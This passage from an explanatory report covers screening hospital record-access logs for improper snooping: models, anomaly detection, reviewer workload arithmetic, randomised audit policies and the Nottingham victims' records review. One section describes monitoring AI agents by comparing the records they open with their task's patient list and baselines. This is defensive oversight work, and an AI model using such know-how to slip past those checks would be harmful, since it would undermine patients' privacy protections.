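Boxwala's features describe an access in general terms, and so they cannot capture the fact that a particular patient's record attracts snoopers. Menon and colleagues added this with collaborative filtering, the technique that streaming services use to predict how much a viewer will like a film. In place of a viewer's rating of a film, the software predicts how likely it is that a given user's access to a given patient's record is improper:

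score = *f*(*w*·*φ*(*a*) + *α*ᵤ·*β*ₚ + *γ*ᵤ + *δ*ₚ + *μ*)

Here *a* is the access, *u* the user and *p* the patient. The values in the last column are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* | Starting level for all accesses, low because violations are rare | −4.0 |
| *γ*ᵤ | How far this user's accesses tend to be violations | 0.5 |
| *δ*ₚ | How far accesses to this patient's record tend to be violations | 1.5 |
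| *α*ᵤ·*β*ₚ | How this user and this patient combine, from hidden traits that the software infers from past cases | 0.8 |
| *w*·*φ*(*a*) | Weighted sum of the known features, such as a shared surname | 2.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 |

The function *f* converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. With the usual logistic function, a total of 1.0 becomes 0.73. In this example, the shared surname and the patient's history add the most to the total, and the user's own history adds little.

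A new patient or user has no history, so the software starts from the average for similar patients or users and adjusts as cases come in. It can also keep a separate set of hidden traits for accesses to relatives' records, since someone who is usually careful may be careless about family.

On the 1,504 labelled Boston accesses, the area under the curve rose from 0.969 for logistic regression to 0.992 for collaborative filtering with known features. Although the increase was small, collaborative filtering cut the false positive rate to less than a quarter at the setting that caught almost every violation.

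However, because the officers had started from suspicious users, every labelled user had either only violations or none. A model given the users' identities could therefore have scored perfectly by memorising which users had violations. To prevent this, Menon and colleagues removed the identities and kept only clusters of similar users and similar patients, so their hospital results do not test the use of personal history that motivated the method. The labelled set also had only 313 users, and some may have been identifiable from their cluster and job features, in which case the published accuracy is too high.

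The security officers cared more about a by-product of the software, a coloured grid, than about its accuracy. The grid had groups of users along one side and groups of patients along the other, and each cell showed the predicted risk. A reviewer can act on a cell without understanding the formula. For example, one cell showed that an access is probably improper when someone who opens more than 200 records a day looks at the record of a patient who died over a year ago.

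### Looking for unusual behaviour

Most hospitals have no collection of labelled cases. Anomaly detection doesn't need one, because it flags accesses that differ from the rest, on the assumption that improper accesses are unusual.

In *A Hybrid Density-Based Outlier Detection Model for Privacy* (2019), Boddy, Hurst and colleagues applied outlier detection to 18 months of log entries from a specialist hospital in Liverpool. Their software scores the device, the user, the patient and the "routine", meaning the combination of functions the user worked through. Each score compares how close an item is to its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours are to theirs. A score near 1 means the item fits in, and a much higher score means it is an outlier. The software averages the four scores and plots the result by date, so an analyst can hover over a point to see when the access took place.

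Boddy and colleagues' software marked 145 of 1,007,727 entries (0.014%) whose average was above 2. That would be a light workload of about eight a month. But the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, had no labels showing which accesses were improper, and left testing with hospital analysts to future work, so we don't know how many of the 145 were improper.

The top-ranked entry gives some idea of what the software was finding:

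| Part of the entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Device | 1.05 |
| User | 1.09 |
| Routine | 13.34 |
| Patient | 1.08 |
| Average | 4.14 |

The user, patient and device in the top-ranked entry were all unremarkable. It ranked first because its routine combined maternity forms, care-area data and admissions data in a rare way. The routine was also the reason for eight of the next nine entries. If three of the four scores are close to 1, the fourth has to exceed about 5 before the average passes 2. A nurse who opened a neighbour's chart on the usual ward computer, through the usual screens, would probably score close to 1 and never appear on the list.

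Some of the same researchers later reported much stronger-looking numbers in *Securing electronic health records against insider-threats* (Hurst, Tekinerdogan and colleagues, 2022). They trained a support vector machine on real data from a UK hospital and reached about 99% accuracy. The labels came from an earlier density-based outlier detector, with anomalous points confirmed in conversation, so the result mainly shows that one program can reproduce another's output. Accuracy is also a poor measure when violations are rare. In the invented hospital with 10 improper accesses in 10,000, software that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

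Commercial products draw on more context. Imprivata (2026) says its anomaly detection weighs factors including how often a user opens records, how they search, where the patient is, and how long ago the patient's last encounter was. The product combines these into an overall risk score. This is a vendor's description, and it gives no figures for how often high-scoring accesses turn out to be improper.

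### What synthetic logs leave unproved

Patient privacy makes real audit logs hard to obtain, so many researchers create artificial ones. Two studies from 2026 used such logs to test newer forms of anomaly detection.

In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) used a variational autoencoder. This neural network compresses the description of each access into a few numbers, then reconstructs the description from them with some error. Because it is trained on mostly ordinary accesses, it reconstructs those more accurately than odd ones, so the size of the error serves as the suspicion score. The software also shows which features contributed most to a score.

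In a test on 2,000 log entries, the program found 106 of 113 anomalies (94% sensitivity) and raised 9 false alarms (92% precision). All the entries were synthetic. Iqbal and colleagues began with 2,000 entries for 50 fictitious users, created anomalies by assigning users to an unrelated department or giving them an unusually large number of records, and then generated thousands of variations.

That precision depends on a test set in which 5.7% of entries were anomalies. At the invented hospital's base rate of 0.1%, the same program's precision would be about 16%.

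The cut-off raises a similar problem. Iqbal and colleagues set it so that 5% of the training entries would exceed it. Flagging 5% of accesses at the Boston hospitals would produce about 9,500 flags a day, far more than any privacy office could review.

Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested an isolation forest, a program that repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate one access from all the others. Unusual accesses need fewer splits. Hoang compared the program with fixed rules on about 500 synthetic sessions, 99 of which were planted anomalies such as access long after discharge or outside working hours.

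The isolation forest caught about 23% of the anomalies, with a precision of about 77%. On a larger and messier set of about 1,000 sessions, its precision rose above 90%, but it caught only about 9% of the anomalies. Hoang also gave the program the share of sessions that were anomalous, an advantage no hospital could provide.

Hoang's results for rules are harder to use. In the baseline run the rules caught none of the 99 anomalies, but according to the paper's abstract, rules caught all the anomalies in a data set of the same size. The rules described the same patterns that Hoang had planted, down to a cut-off of 14 days after discharge, so a perfect score shows only that the program works as written.

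Results on simulated data can also vary widely with the design of the test. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* used simulated data and found a best precision of 65.5% in one comparison of methods and 99.8% when the methods were trained on both malicious and ordinary behaviour.

Synthetic logs are useful for finding programming errors and comparing methods without exposing patient data. They don't show that real snooping resembles the anomalies researchers plant. Iqbal's program looks for people in the wrong department or with too many records, and a receptionist who opens one neighbour's record in the middle of a shift fits neither pattern. Real hospitals are also messier, because staff cover for each other and change wards. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge both problems and plan to test on real logs. Until somebody does, these figures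 are weak grounds for buying a product or reducing human review.

### Reasons that users type in

Screening software can also use the reasons staff give when they override the block on a restricted record. These reasons are the only direct evidence in the log of why someone opened the record. But they come from the person whose access is in question, and Rostad and Edsberg found that many were preset or uninformative. Software that accepted "patient care" as an explanation would clear almost everyone.

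The reason staff give for opening a record is more useful when the software can check it. If a doctor writes "on call for Ward 6", the software can check this against the rota and the ward list and flag the access if either doesn't match. This is explanation-based auditing in which the user suggests the template. The software can't check a vague reason, so it helps to ask staff to choose a specific one and name the ward or the referring colleague.

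Software can also sort overrides without relying on the typed reason. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* describes a method that divided more than 60,000 real transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. It needed little data and no labels. Hospital staff and a group of outside experts checked the results by hand, and the hospital's data protection officer now concentrates on the questionable transactions instead of random samples. That saves effort, but without any random checks the hospital could not learn which transactions the method wrongly classes as plausible.

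### Sequence models and language models

The methods described so far mostly judge one access at a time, but the order of events can also be revealing. A user who searches for a surname, opens the only match, goes straight to the psychiatric notes and closes the record has taken four steps that are each permitted but look more suspicious together. A sequence model learns which events usually follow others and gives a high suspicion score to an unlikely series. Many sequence models use the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

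There is little evidence that this works on hospital access logs. Hoang describes EHR-BERT, a 2024 transformer that looks for anomalies in sequences of clinical events and insurance claim codes, and says it produces fewer false positives than older methods. But finding anomalies in what happened to patients is a different problem from deciding whether a member of staff had a reason to look at a record. Hoang also warns that such models need a lot of computing power and that compliance staff would struggle to explain their alerts.

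Iqbal and colleagues suggest that researchers could retrain two other transformers, TransformEHR and Foresight, on access logs. Both were built mainly to predict patients' clinical outcomes. Language models may be useful sooner for helping reviewers investigate accesses that have already been flagged.

### Screening AI agents

Every baseline described above comes from people, or from invented users who behave like people. A nurse works shifts, uses a handful of computers, and needs time to read a chart. The AI agent that summarised Ward 6 for Dr Lund opened 30 charts in 40 seconds from a server. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes a security framework that learns normal user activity and treats a high volume of data requests over a short period as a sign of an attacker, so it would raise an alert about the ward agent every morning.

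If the agent works under Lund's login and the hospital raises the threshold to stop these alarms, the software may also stop flagging a person who uses that account to copy records in bulk.

Agents can disrupt the screening of staff in less obvious ways. Suppose the ward agent opens the radiographer's chart by mistake under Lund's login. If Lund opens the same chart out of curiosity that afternoon, explanation-based auditing will dismiss this as a repeat access. An agent with its own account can instead distort the working groups. If it opens every patient's record, it is linked to every member of staff, and unrelated teams may be merged into one group. A hospital can avoid both errors by leaving agents' accesses out of these calculations, but only if its log distinguishes them from staff accesses.

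A hospital could give each agent its own baseline, in line with the Health Sector Coordinating Council's advice to document every agent's normal behaviour. This would reveal sudden changes, for example if an agent that had only read chart summaries began to open psychiatric notes. However, a software update can change an agent's normal behaviour overnight. A mistake that an agent has made since its first day, such as the ward agent's habit of looking patients up by name, would also never stand out, because it would be part of the baseline.

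An agent does have one thing that a member of staff usually lacks, which is a written request for each piece of work. Software can therefore compare what the agent did with what the task required:

1. It collects all accesses that carry the same request number. For Lund's request there are 30.
2. It takes the list of patients that the task covers from a system that the agent cannot change. The ward list at 07:02 has 29 names.
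3. It subtracts the second list from the first. One record is left over, and it belongs to the radiographer.
4. It checks whether the agent's actions fit the task. A request for a summary gives the agent no reason to change a prescription.

The comparison needs no labels and no measure of normal speed, and it would have caught the ward agent's mistake on the first morning. It works as an explanation template that links the patient to the ward list, the ward list to the request, and the request to the agent. None of the accuracy figures above came from tests on AI agents, so the number of false alarms it would raise is unknown. Patients who moved between wards at 07:00 would probably cause some.

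The method works best when the task implies a definite list of records, as with "Summarise the patients on Ward 6" or a search of a clinic's diabetic register. If a doctor asks an agent to find "anything relevant" to a difficult diagnosis, the software can check only broad limits, such as whether the agent stayed within the patient's own record.

Comparing the records an agent opened with its task also doesn't show whether the request was appropriate. If Lund asked the agent to summarise a neighbour's chart, the agent would open exactly the record the task required, and the comparison would not flag the access. The software also has to screen Lund's connection to the patient, as it would if Lund had opened the chart by hand.

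## Working out how many flags people must review

Every screening method ends with a list of flags for people to check. A hospital can estimate how long that list will be, and how much staff time it will take, from five numbers:

- *N*, the number of accesses in a month
- *b*, the base rate
- *s*, the sensitivity
- *f*, the false positive rate
- *t*, the average number of minutes a review takes

expected flags = *N* × (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

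precision = *N* × *s* × *b* ÷ expected flags

reviewer hours = expected flags × *t* ÷ 60

The first formula adds the improper accesses that the software catches to the proper ones that it flags by mistake.

### An illustrative month

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000,000 accesses to patient records a month, of which 100 are improper. Its software has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and each flag takes 20 minutes to review.

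| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improper accesses flagged | 100 × 80% | 80 |
| Proper accesses flagged | 999,900 × 0.5% | about 5,000 |
| Expected flags | 80 + 5,000 | about 5,080 |
| Precision | 80 ÷ 5,080 | 1.6% |
| Reviewer hours | 5,080 × 20 ÷ 60 | about 1,690 |

If a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month, the hospital needs more than eleven. They would spend almost all of their time on false positives. Halving the false positive rate would cut the work to about 860 hours, whereas raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 20 flags, or less than seven hours. In practice, sensitivity and the false positive rate rise together, because a lower cut-off for suspicion catches more improper accesses but also flags more proper ones.

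The invented rate of 0.5% is within the range seen at one real hospital. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, report that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had about 1.8 million accesses and more than 30,000 flags on a typical workday, or about 1.7%. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, used logs from the same centre but counted each pairing of employee and patient only once a day and looked at just four rules: same surname, same department, same address, and homes within half a mile of each other. That left about 192,000 accesses and 460 flags a day, or 0.24%. At 20 minutes per flag, 460 flags would take 153 hours to review each day, and 30,000 flags would take 10,000 hours.

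Requiring several warning signs at once can shorten the list. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Summary of Proactive Monitoring Procedures for Secure Individual Identifiable Health Information* (2014) advises that more specific criteria produce fewer false positives. In the Vanderbilt counts, about 280 flags a day involved a shared surname, but only 58 involved both a shared surname and a shared address. Requiring both would cut surname flags by about four-fifths, but would no longer flag a clerk who looks up a brother living at a different address.

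Buyers of screening software often see a precision figure but no false positive rate. They can work out the second from the first if they know the sensitivity and the base rate in the test:

*f* = *s* × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

Fixed rules caught all 99 anomalies in Hoang's 500 simulated sessions with a precision of about 85%, which gives a false positive rate of 4.4% under the formula. At that rate, the rules would produce about 43,700 flags in the illustrative month, and 0.2% of those flags would be for improper access.

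### What an explanation filter saves

Suppose the hospital first sets aside accesses with an ordinary explanation, such as an appointment. If this removes 95% of the proper accesses and none of the improper ones, 49,995 proper and 100 improper accesses remain. With the same error rates as before, the software would flag about 250 of the proper accesses and 80 of the improper ones. Reviewing these 330 flags would take 110 hours, which one reviewer could handle.

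The error rates will probably change. An access explained by an appointment seldom looks suspicious, so many of the accesses that the filter removes would never have been flagged. Hedda and colleagues' clinical reasons explained at most 43% of high-risk accesses, while Fabbri and LeFevre's templates explained 94% of all accesses. The two studies used different explanations, so the comparison is rough. If a filter removed 43% of the 5,000 false positives, 2,850 would remain, and the false positive rate among the unexplained accesses would be 5.7%, more than eleven times the original rate.

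The filter will also treat some improper accesses as explained, such as when nurses snoop on patients in the wards where they work. If it removes 30 of the 100, the software checks only the remaining 70 and, at 80% sensitivity, flags 56.

| | Flags | Improper accesses flagged | Precision | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,080 | 80 | 1.6% | 1,690 |
| Filter, error rates unchanged | 330 | 80 | 24% | 110 |
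| Filter, error rates worse | 2,910 | 56 | 1.9% | 970 |

In the last row, the filter still saves about 720 hours a month, but it removes 24 improper accesses that reviewers would otherwise have seen. Before switching the filter on, a hospital can find out which row it is closer to by counting how many of last month's flags and how many of its past confirmed violations the filter would have removed.

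### When AI agents double the log

Now suppose the hospital introduces AI agents that open another 1,000,000 records a month, none of them improperly. If the software flags their accesses at the same 0.5% rate, the total nearly doubles, to about 10,080 flags and 3,360 hours of review. Reviewers still find the same 80 improper accesses, so precision falls to 0.8%.

Grouping accesses by request can avoid most of this extra work, but only if the software judges each request as a whole. At 30 accesses per request, as in Dr Lund's ward summary, the agents' million accesses come from about 33,300 requests. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of requests, reviewers get 167 extra flags, or 56 hours of work. If it instead scores each access separately and then merges flags that share a request number, grouping removes little of the extra work. With independent errors, each request would have a 14%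 chance (1 − 0.995³⁰) of at least one false flag, which would give reviewers about 4,650 flagged requests. Real errors tend to cluster, so the number would probably be lower.

### How much reviewing privacy offices can do

Few privacy offices have eleven people. SAI360's *2025 HIPAA Benchmark Report* (2025) comes from a compliance software vendor, working with a consultancy, and covers 227 respondents at US health organisations, about 40% of them in hospitals or health systems. The staffing of their privacy offices was as follows:

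| Privacy office staff | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than one full-time person | 38% |
| One full-time person | 29% |
| More than one | 33% |

These people also write policies, train staff and answer questions about contracts, and 26% of respondents said investigations took the most planning and resources. The hours available for reviewing flags must also cover other leads, since 84% said their organisations detected most incidents through employees' reports, 63% through monitoring of access and 62% through patients' complaints (they could choose several). About 35% used software to monitor access automatically.

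Privacy teams may be getting smaller. In a 2026 report by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. The survey covered more than 1,800 privacy professionals in many industries, so it is weak evidence about hospitals.

Nobody seems to have published a measured time per case, so the 20 minutes in the example is an assumption. An average can also combine quick and slow reviews. Suppose nine out of ten flags take 5 minutes each to close by checking the staff rota, and the tenth takes 3 hours of calls and interviews. The average is 22.5 minutes, but the long cases take 80% of the time. The hospital would save more time by shortening its interviews than by speeding up its rota checks.

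Vendors' figures give some idea of scale, though vendors have an interest in making manual review look hopeless. Arthur (2025), who works for the monitoring software vendor Bluesight, writes in *Beyond the Breach* that the average hospital has 60 million auditable events a month and checks 1,000 of them by hand. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 checks would take 333 hours, more than two full-time reviewers could do. One person could do them only by spending nine minutes on each and having no other duties.

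*Community Hospital saves time transforms privacy program with proactive monitoring*, a case study of an Imprivata product, reports that a 60-bed hospital in Colorado with about 1,000 employees saved 8 to 10 hours a week on audits. It doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't work out the time per case.

Totals from different hospitals are hard to compare. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018) reports that screening software analysed more than 30 million accesses there every day, so Johns Hopkins would pass Arthur's monthly average in two days. Differences in size can't explain all of the gap, and one count may include every line in the log while the other leaves some out. A hospital that uses the formulas above should therefore check that its number of accesses and its false positive rate use the same unit.

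### Which flags are worth a review

A review costs about the same whatever it finds. Let *C* be that cost, *V* the value of catching an improper access, and *p* the probability that the flagged access is improper. On average the review gains *p* × *V* and costs *C*, so it is worth doing when:

*p* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *V*

At $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. The threshold then depends on what the hospital thinks a catch is worth:

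| Value of catching one improper access | Review if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| $500 | 4% |
| $2,000 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 0.2% |

In the illustrative month, reviewing all 5,080 flags costs about $101,600, or $1,270 for each improper access found. That average is below the $2,000 that finding one is worth, but it may combine a small group of strong flags with a large group of weak ones. Suppose that 580 high-scoring flags include 60 of the improper accesses and the other 4,500 include 20. Finding each one in the second group costs $4,500. By the threshold, the hospital should review only the first group, where the probability of improper access is about 10%, compared with 0.4% in the second. Review would take 193 hours instead of 1,690 and find 60 improper accesses instead of 80.

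The value of a catch is the hardest number to estimate. It includes stopping an employee who would have gone on snooping, telling the patient what happened, and discouraging others. It should also vary with the record, since reading a colleague's psychiatric notes does more harm than reading an appointment time. The value of catching one curious clerk can't be as high as the $9.8 million that Arthur cites as the average cost of a privacy breach, which presumably reflects thefts of very many records. At $9.8 million, the threshold would be one in 490,000, and the hospital would have to review all of its million accesses every month, because even the average access has a one in 10,000 chance of being improper.

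The rule also works only if *p* is a real probability, which a suspicion score often isn't. When software is trained on judged cases, its scores reflect how common violations were in the training set. The set used by Menon and colleagues had about one violation for every seven safe accesses, whereas the illustrative month has one for every 9,999. To correct for this difference, the hospital multiplies the odds implied by the score by 7 ÷ 9,999, or about 0.0007. A score of 0.5 then becomes a probability of 0.07%, and a score of 0.99 becomes about 6.5%.

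This correction assumes the labelled accesses were otherwise typical, which the Boston ones were not. A simpler check is to keep a tally of what reviewers find. If they found 6 improper accesses among the last 200 flags that scored above 0.9, 3% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next flag in that range is improper.

A hospital that follows up on every alert, as UNC Health does, has to apply the threshold earlier, when it sets the software's cut-off.

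### Spending a fixed number of hours

Most privacy offices can't choose how many hours they have. With one reviewer and 150 hours, the illustrative hospital can check 450 flags a month. How many improper accesses it finds depends on how it picks them:

| Method | Improper accesses found in a month |
|---|---|
| Highest scores first | about 47 |
| Random choice among all 5,080 flags | about 7 |
| Random choice among all 1,000,000 accesses | 0.045, or one every 22 months |

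The first row uses the invented split between strong and weak flags. Reviewers find the most improper accesses per hour by starting with the highest-scoring flags and working down, provided the scores rank flags well and staff don't change their behaviour in response.

Purely random checks find very little. A case study by FairWarning, a monitoring vendor, describes a 535-bed hospital in Mississippi that had been doing ten manual audits of patients' records a quarter. The vendor reports that its software found nearly 50 inappropriate accesses in the first week.

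Random checks are more useful for deterring improper access than for finding rare violations that the software misses. If reviewers always start from the top of the list and never reach the bottom, an employee who works out the order knows which records they can open without being caught. Random checks rarely find the missed violations. The illustrative software leaves 20 improper accesses unflagged among about 995,000, so a reviewer who checked 450 unflagged accesses every month would find one about every nine years.

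### Audit games

Game theory offers a way to choose how unpredictable the checks should be. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, model a hospital and an employee who might snoop. The hospital moves first. It commits to a probability *p* of reviewing each access and to a level of punishment *x*. The employee learns this policy and then chooses the access with the best expected payoff:

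employee's payoff = *p* × (payoff if reviewed − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × payoff if not reviewed

hospital's payoff = *p* × payoff if reviewed + (1 − *p*) × payoff if not reviewed − *a* × *x*

The last term is the harm that punishment does to the hospital. Heavy penalties make the workplace fearful, so Blocki and colleagues don't let the hospital simply set the punishment as high as it likes. They also assume the policy is public. Employees may know that reviewers check one surname flag in six, as long as they can't predict which flags will be checked.

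Two categories are enough to show why a predictable order fails. Yan and colleagues' 2019 study gives daily averages for Vanderbilt and payoffs, in arbitrary units, whose size is based on an expert's advice.

| | Same surname | Same department |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 197 | 29 |
| Employee's gain if nobody reviews the access | 400 | 400 |
| Employee's loss if somebody does | 2,000 | 2,250 |

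Snooping on someone with the same surname stops paying when *p* × 2,000 is at least (1 − *p*) × 400. That gives a review probability of 400 ÷ 2,400, or 16.7%, which means 33 of the 197 flags. For co-workers the figure is 400 ÷ 2,650, or 15.1%, which means 5 of the 29. A hospital that can do 38 reviews a day therefore has just enough to deter both kinds of snooping, if it spreads them correctly:

| How the hospital uses 38 reviews | Surname flags reviewed | Co-worker flags reviewed | Employee's best expected payoff |
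|---|---|---|---|
| Co-worker flags first | 9 of 197 | 29 of 29 | +290, from a surname access |
| Surname flags first | 38 of 197 | 0 of 29 | +400, from a co-worker access |
| Random choice within each category | 33 of 197 | 5 of 29 | Below zero |

Reviewing the category where a violation does more damage first leaves the other category with almost no protection. The random policy leaves 188 flags a day unreviewed, but it still makes every flagged access not worth the risk.

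The result is sensitive to its inputs. If the loss for a surname violation were 1,000 instead of 2,000, the hospital would have to review about 56 surname flags a day. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the improper accesses they looked at, it would have to review about 41. The standard models assume that a review always finds the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper on audit policies, still lists "noisy or partial verification" as an open problem.

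Hospitals also can't give every case to every reviewer. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to reviewers who may handle only certain cases, such as managers who check only their own staff. These restrictions limit how likely a case is to be reviewed. For example, if only two reviewers may see psychiatric records and each can review one case a day, they can review at most two of ten flags that arrive that day. The average chance of review is then at most 20% even if other reviewers are free, so a snoop who knew this might prefer psychiatric records.

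### Results on Vanderbilt's logs

Yan and colleagues' 2018 study tested a random policy on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's logs. The four rules and their combinations made seven categories, which together produced about 420 flags a day. Each day the hospital would draw the order of the categories at random, using preset probabilities, and review the flags in that order, up to a fixed maximum for each category. The comparison policies used a purely random order, random maximums, or a fixed order that began with the most serious category.

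The optimised policy left the hospital with smaller expected losses than any other policy. At 90 or more reviews a day, the expected loss was zero, meaning that no employee in the model gained from snooping. Ninety reviews cover a little over a fifth of the flags and take 30 hours of work a day, at 20 minutes each. The fixed order tended to do very poorly, for the same reason as in the two-category example.

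The 2019 study added warnings, which let a hospital deter more snooping with the same number of reviews. When an employee tries to open a record that triggers a flag, the system sometimes displays a message that the access may be investigated and asks whether to proceed. Suppose the hospital can review only 10% of surname flags, which would deter nobody without warnings because deterrence requires 16.7%. It warns a random 60% of the users who trigger these flags and takes all its reviews from that group. A warned user then faces a review probability of 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%, and a rational snoop gives up.

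In the simulations, warnings improved the hospital's expected result by 16% with 30 reviews a day and by 77% with 70, when the researchers set the harm from scaring off an honest user at its lowest. That harm matters because the warnings reach many more honest users than snoops. In Vanderbilt's existing warning system, 18.6% of warned users quit. At that rate, warning 60% of the hospital's 197 surname users would turn back about 22 people a day, some of whom would presumably have needed the record for their work. A snoop might also keep trying until no warning appeared, so the hospital has to reserve some reviews for repeated attempts.

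Both studies calculated what perfectly rational employees would do, without testing whether changing the hospital's actual reviews reduced snooping. The 2018 study chose its payoffs ad hoc, as its authors acknowledge, and its model treated every sampled employee as someone who might snoop. Real employees are less calculating, and a precise review probability can't deter someone who doesn't know the rule, as some staff in Boxwala's hospital system didn't.

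The models also leave out accesses that trigger no flag, which have no chance of being reviewed. The hospital can give them a small chance by reserving some reviews for them. These reviews will find almost nothing, as the earlier calculation showed, but they let the hospital truthfully tell staff that any access may be checked.

### Where deterrence fails for AI agents

Deterrence depends on the punishment term in the employee's payoff, and an AI agent has no equivalent. The hospital can't dismiss or fine it, and the ward agent that opened the radiographer's chart gained nothing from it. Telling the agent that reviewers check one request in six would not have fixed its search by name. Reviewing an agent more often reduces improper accesses only when reviewers find a fault and somebody corrects it.

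The people around the agent do respond to incentives. Dr Lund can lose a job over an improper request, and the vendor can lose a contract over a faulty product. Unpredictable checks on the requests staff give to agents therefore still make sense.

The threshold for review is lower for the agent's own faults because software repeats its mistakes. If the ward agent opens one wrong chart every morning, correcting the fault prevents about 30 improper accesses in the next month. If preventing each one is worth $2,000 and a review costs $20, a flag is worth reviewing when the chance of such a fault exceeds one in 3,000, compared with one in 100 for a single improper access.

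Random samples are also more useful for checking an AI agent than for catching snoops, because a fault may affect a sizeable share of the agent's requests. If one request in 100 opens a wrong record, a random sample of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample would take about 100 hours at 20 minutes per request, and the hospital would have to repeat the review after every major update. A fault in one request in 1,000 would need a sample of about 3,000, or 1,000 hours of review. For faults that rare, a hospital has to rely on software that compares the records an agent opened with the list of patients its task covered.

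## Reviewing a flagged access step by step

A reviewer begins with checks that take minutes and disturb nobody, such as reading the full log and the ward's records. The reviewer interviews the line manager and the employee only if these checks don't explain the access. Interviews take hours, and a nurse who has had to justify a routine access may hesitate before opening the next record.

The fullest public account of such a review comes from Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust. On 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane killed three people and seriously injured three others. The trust treated the victims, and staff who had no part in that care opened the victims' records. A public inquiry has published three statements by the trust's medical director, the first of which is *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026).

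### What the Nottingham review took

The trust, which has about 19,000 staff, learned of the problem only because the bereaved families' lawyers started asking questions in autumn 2024. In February 2025 its Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for keeping patients' information confidential, read the logs for the three people who died and estimated that 20 to 30 accesses had been improper.

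The trust's managers then held a fact-finding meeting with each employee whose access needed explaining, and a group of senior staff reviewed the managers' reports. Anyone the group could not clear went on to a second stage, a formal investigation by an outside consultant, followed by a disciplinary hearing if there was a case to answer. The numbers below combine figures from the *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026) with the position in May 2026 from the *Third Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026).

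| Records opened | People to check | Cleared at first stage | Formally investigated | First stage unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased victims, first audit | 98 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Surviving victims, first audit | 164 | 81 | 61 | 22 |
| Deceased victims, later audit | 50 | 8 | 5 | 37 |
| Surviving victims, later audit | 542 | 0 | 0 | 542 |

A name in the log was weak evidence of wrongdoing, even in a notorious case. About half of the people who opened the deceased victims' records had a work reason, and the formal investigations found no case against nine others.

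The first outcomes came in May 2026, about 15 months after the fact-finding began. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations* lists 11 dismissals, 12 final written warnings and two first written warnings.

News reports disagree about how many people the trust dismissed in total. LBC's *More NHS staff sacked over access to Nottingham attack victims' medical records* reported that the trust had dismissed "a further 15" people. Formosa Deportiva's *Fifteen NHS staff sacked after accessing medical records of Valdo Calocane victims* gives 15 as the total so far, alongside 15 final and two first written warnings, and UA.News' *15 NHS staff sacked over improper access to medical records in Nottingham* attributes the same figures to the Guardian. It is more likely that 15 is the total. If the later dismissals and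 warnings were all new, the trust would have punished 57 people, but by May it had formally investigated only 53 over the deceased victims' records. If 15 is the total, the trust dismissed four more people after the May announcement.

In the summer of 2026, Cambridge University Hospitals was at a much earlier stage. About 40 of its staff had opened the record of a three-year-old boy hurt in a crocodile pit in June. *NHS staff snooping on medical records is ‘disgraceful breach of patient trust’* (Henrys, 2026) reports that the trust referred itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and was checking whether each person had a legitimate reason. Some presumably did, since many people help to treat an injured child. The trust had also dismissed five staff for improper access in separate cases.

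### Confirming the log entry

Consider an invented case. Tom Reid, a nurse on an orthopaedic ward, has opened the record of Anna Costa, a physiotherapist at the same hospital. Screening software has flagged this as access to a co-worker's record. The log for Reid's account reads:

| Time | Action | Record | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:46:20 | Record Medication Given | Another patient | WARD9-03 |
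| 21:47:10 | Search by Name | "Costa" | WARD9-03 |
| 21:47:22 | View Chart Summary | Anna Costa | WARD9-03 |
| 21:47:41 | View Clinic Letter (Psychiatry) | Anna Costa | WARD9-03 |
| 21:49:05 | Close Record | Anna Costa | WARD9-03 |

The reviewer first checks that the record belongs to the physiotherapist, not a namesake, and then tries to establish who was at the keyboard. Reid's account was used to record a medicine on the same computer 50 seconds before the search, so a colleague probably did not borrow an open session. If Reid's badge had been used to open a door in another building at 21:47, the reviewer would have to look for someone else.

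The case would end here if Reid had opened the record by mistake. NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for health and care professionals* states that opening the record of someone with the same name as the intended patient is not unlawful. A user who makes this mistake usually closes the record within seconds and opens the right one. Reid kept the record open for 103 seconds and did not open the record of any other patient named Costa.

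An incomplete log can mislead a reviewer more than a wrong entry can. The Nottingham trust ran 455 computer systems, and its first audits covered the five that all specialities used. When it audited those five more thoroughly and added four others, it found the 592 people in the last two rows of the table above. A narrow search had already misled a neighbouring trust, Nottinghamshire Healthcare. In 2024 it asked whether any of its own staff had opened the deceased victims' records. The answer in November was that none had, but in December it identified a clinician who worked for both trusts.

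### Looking for a care relationship

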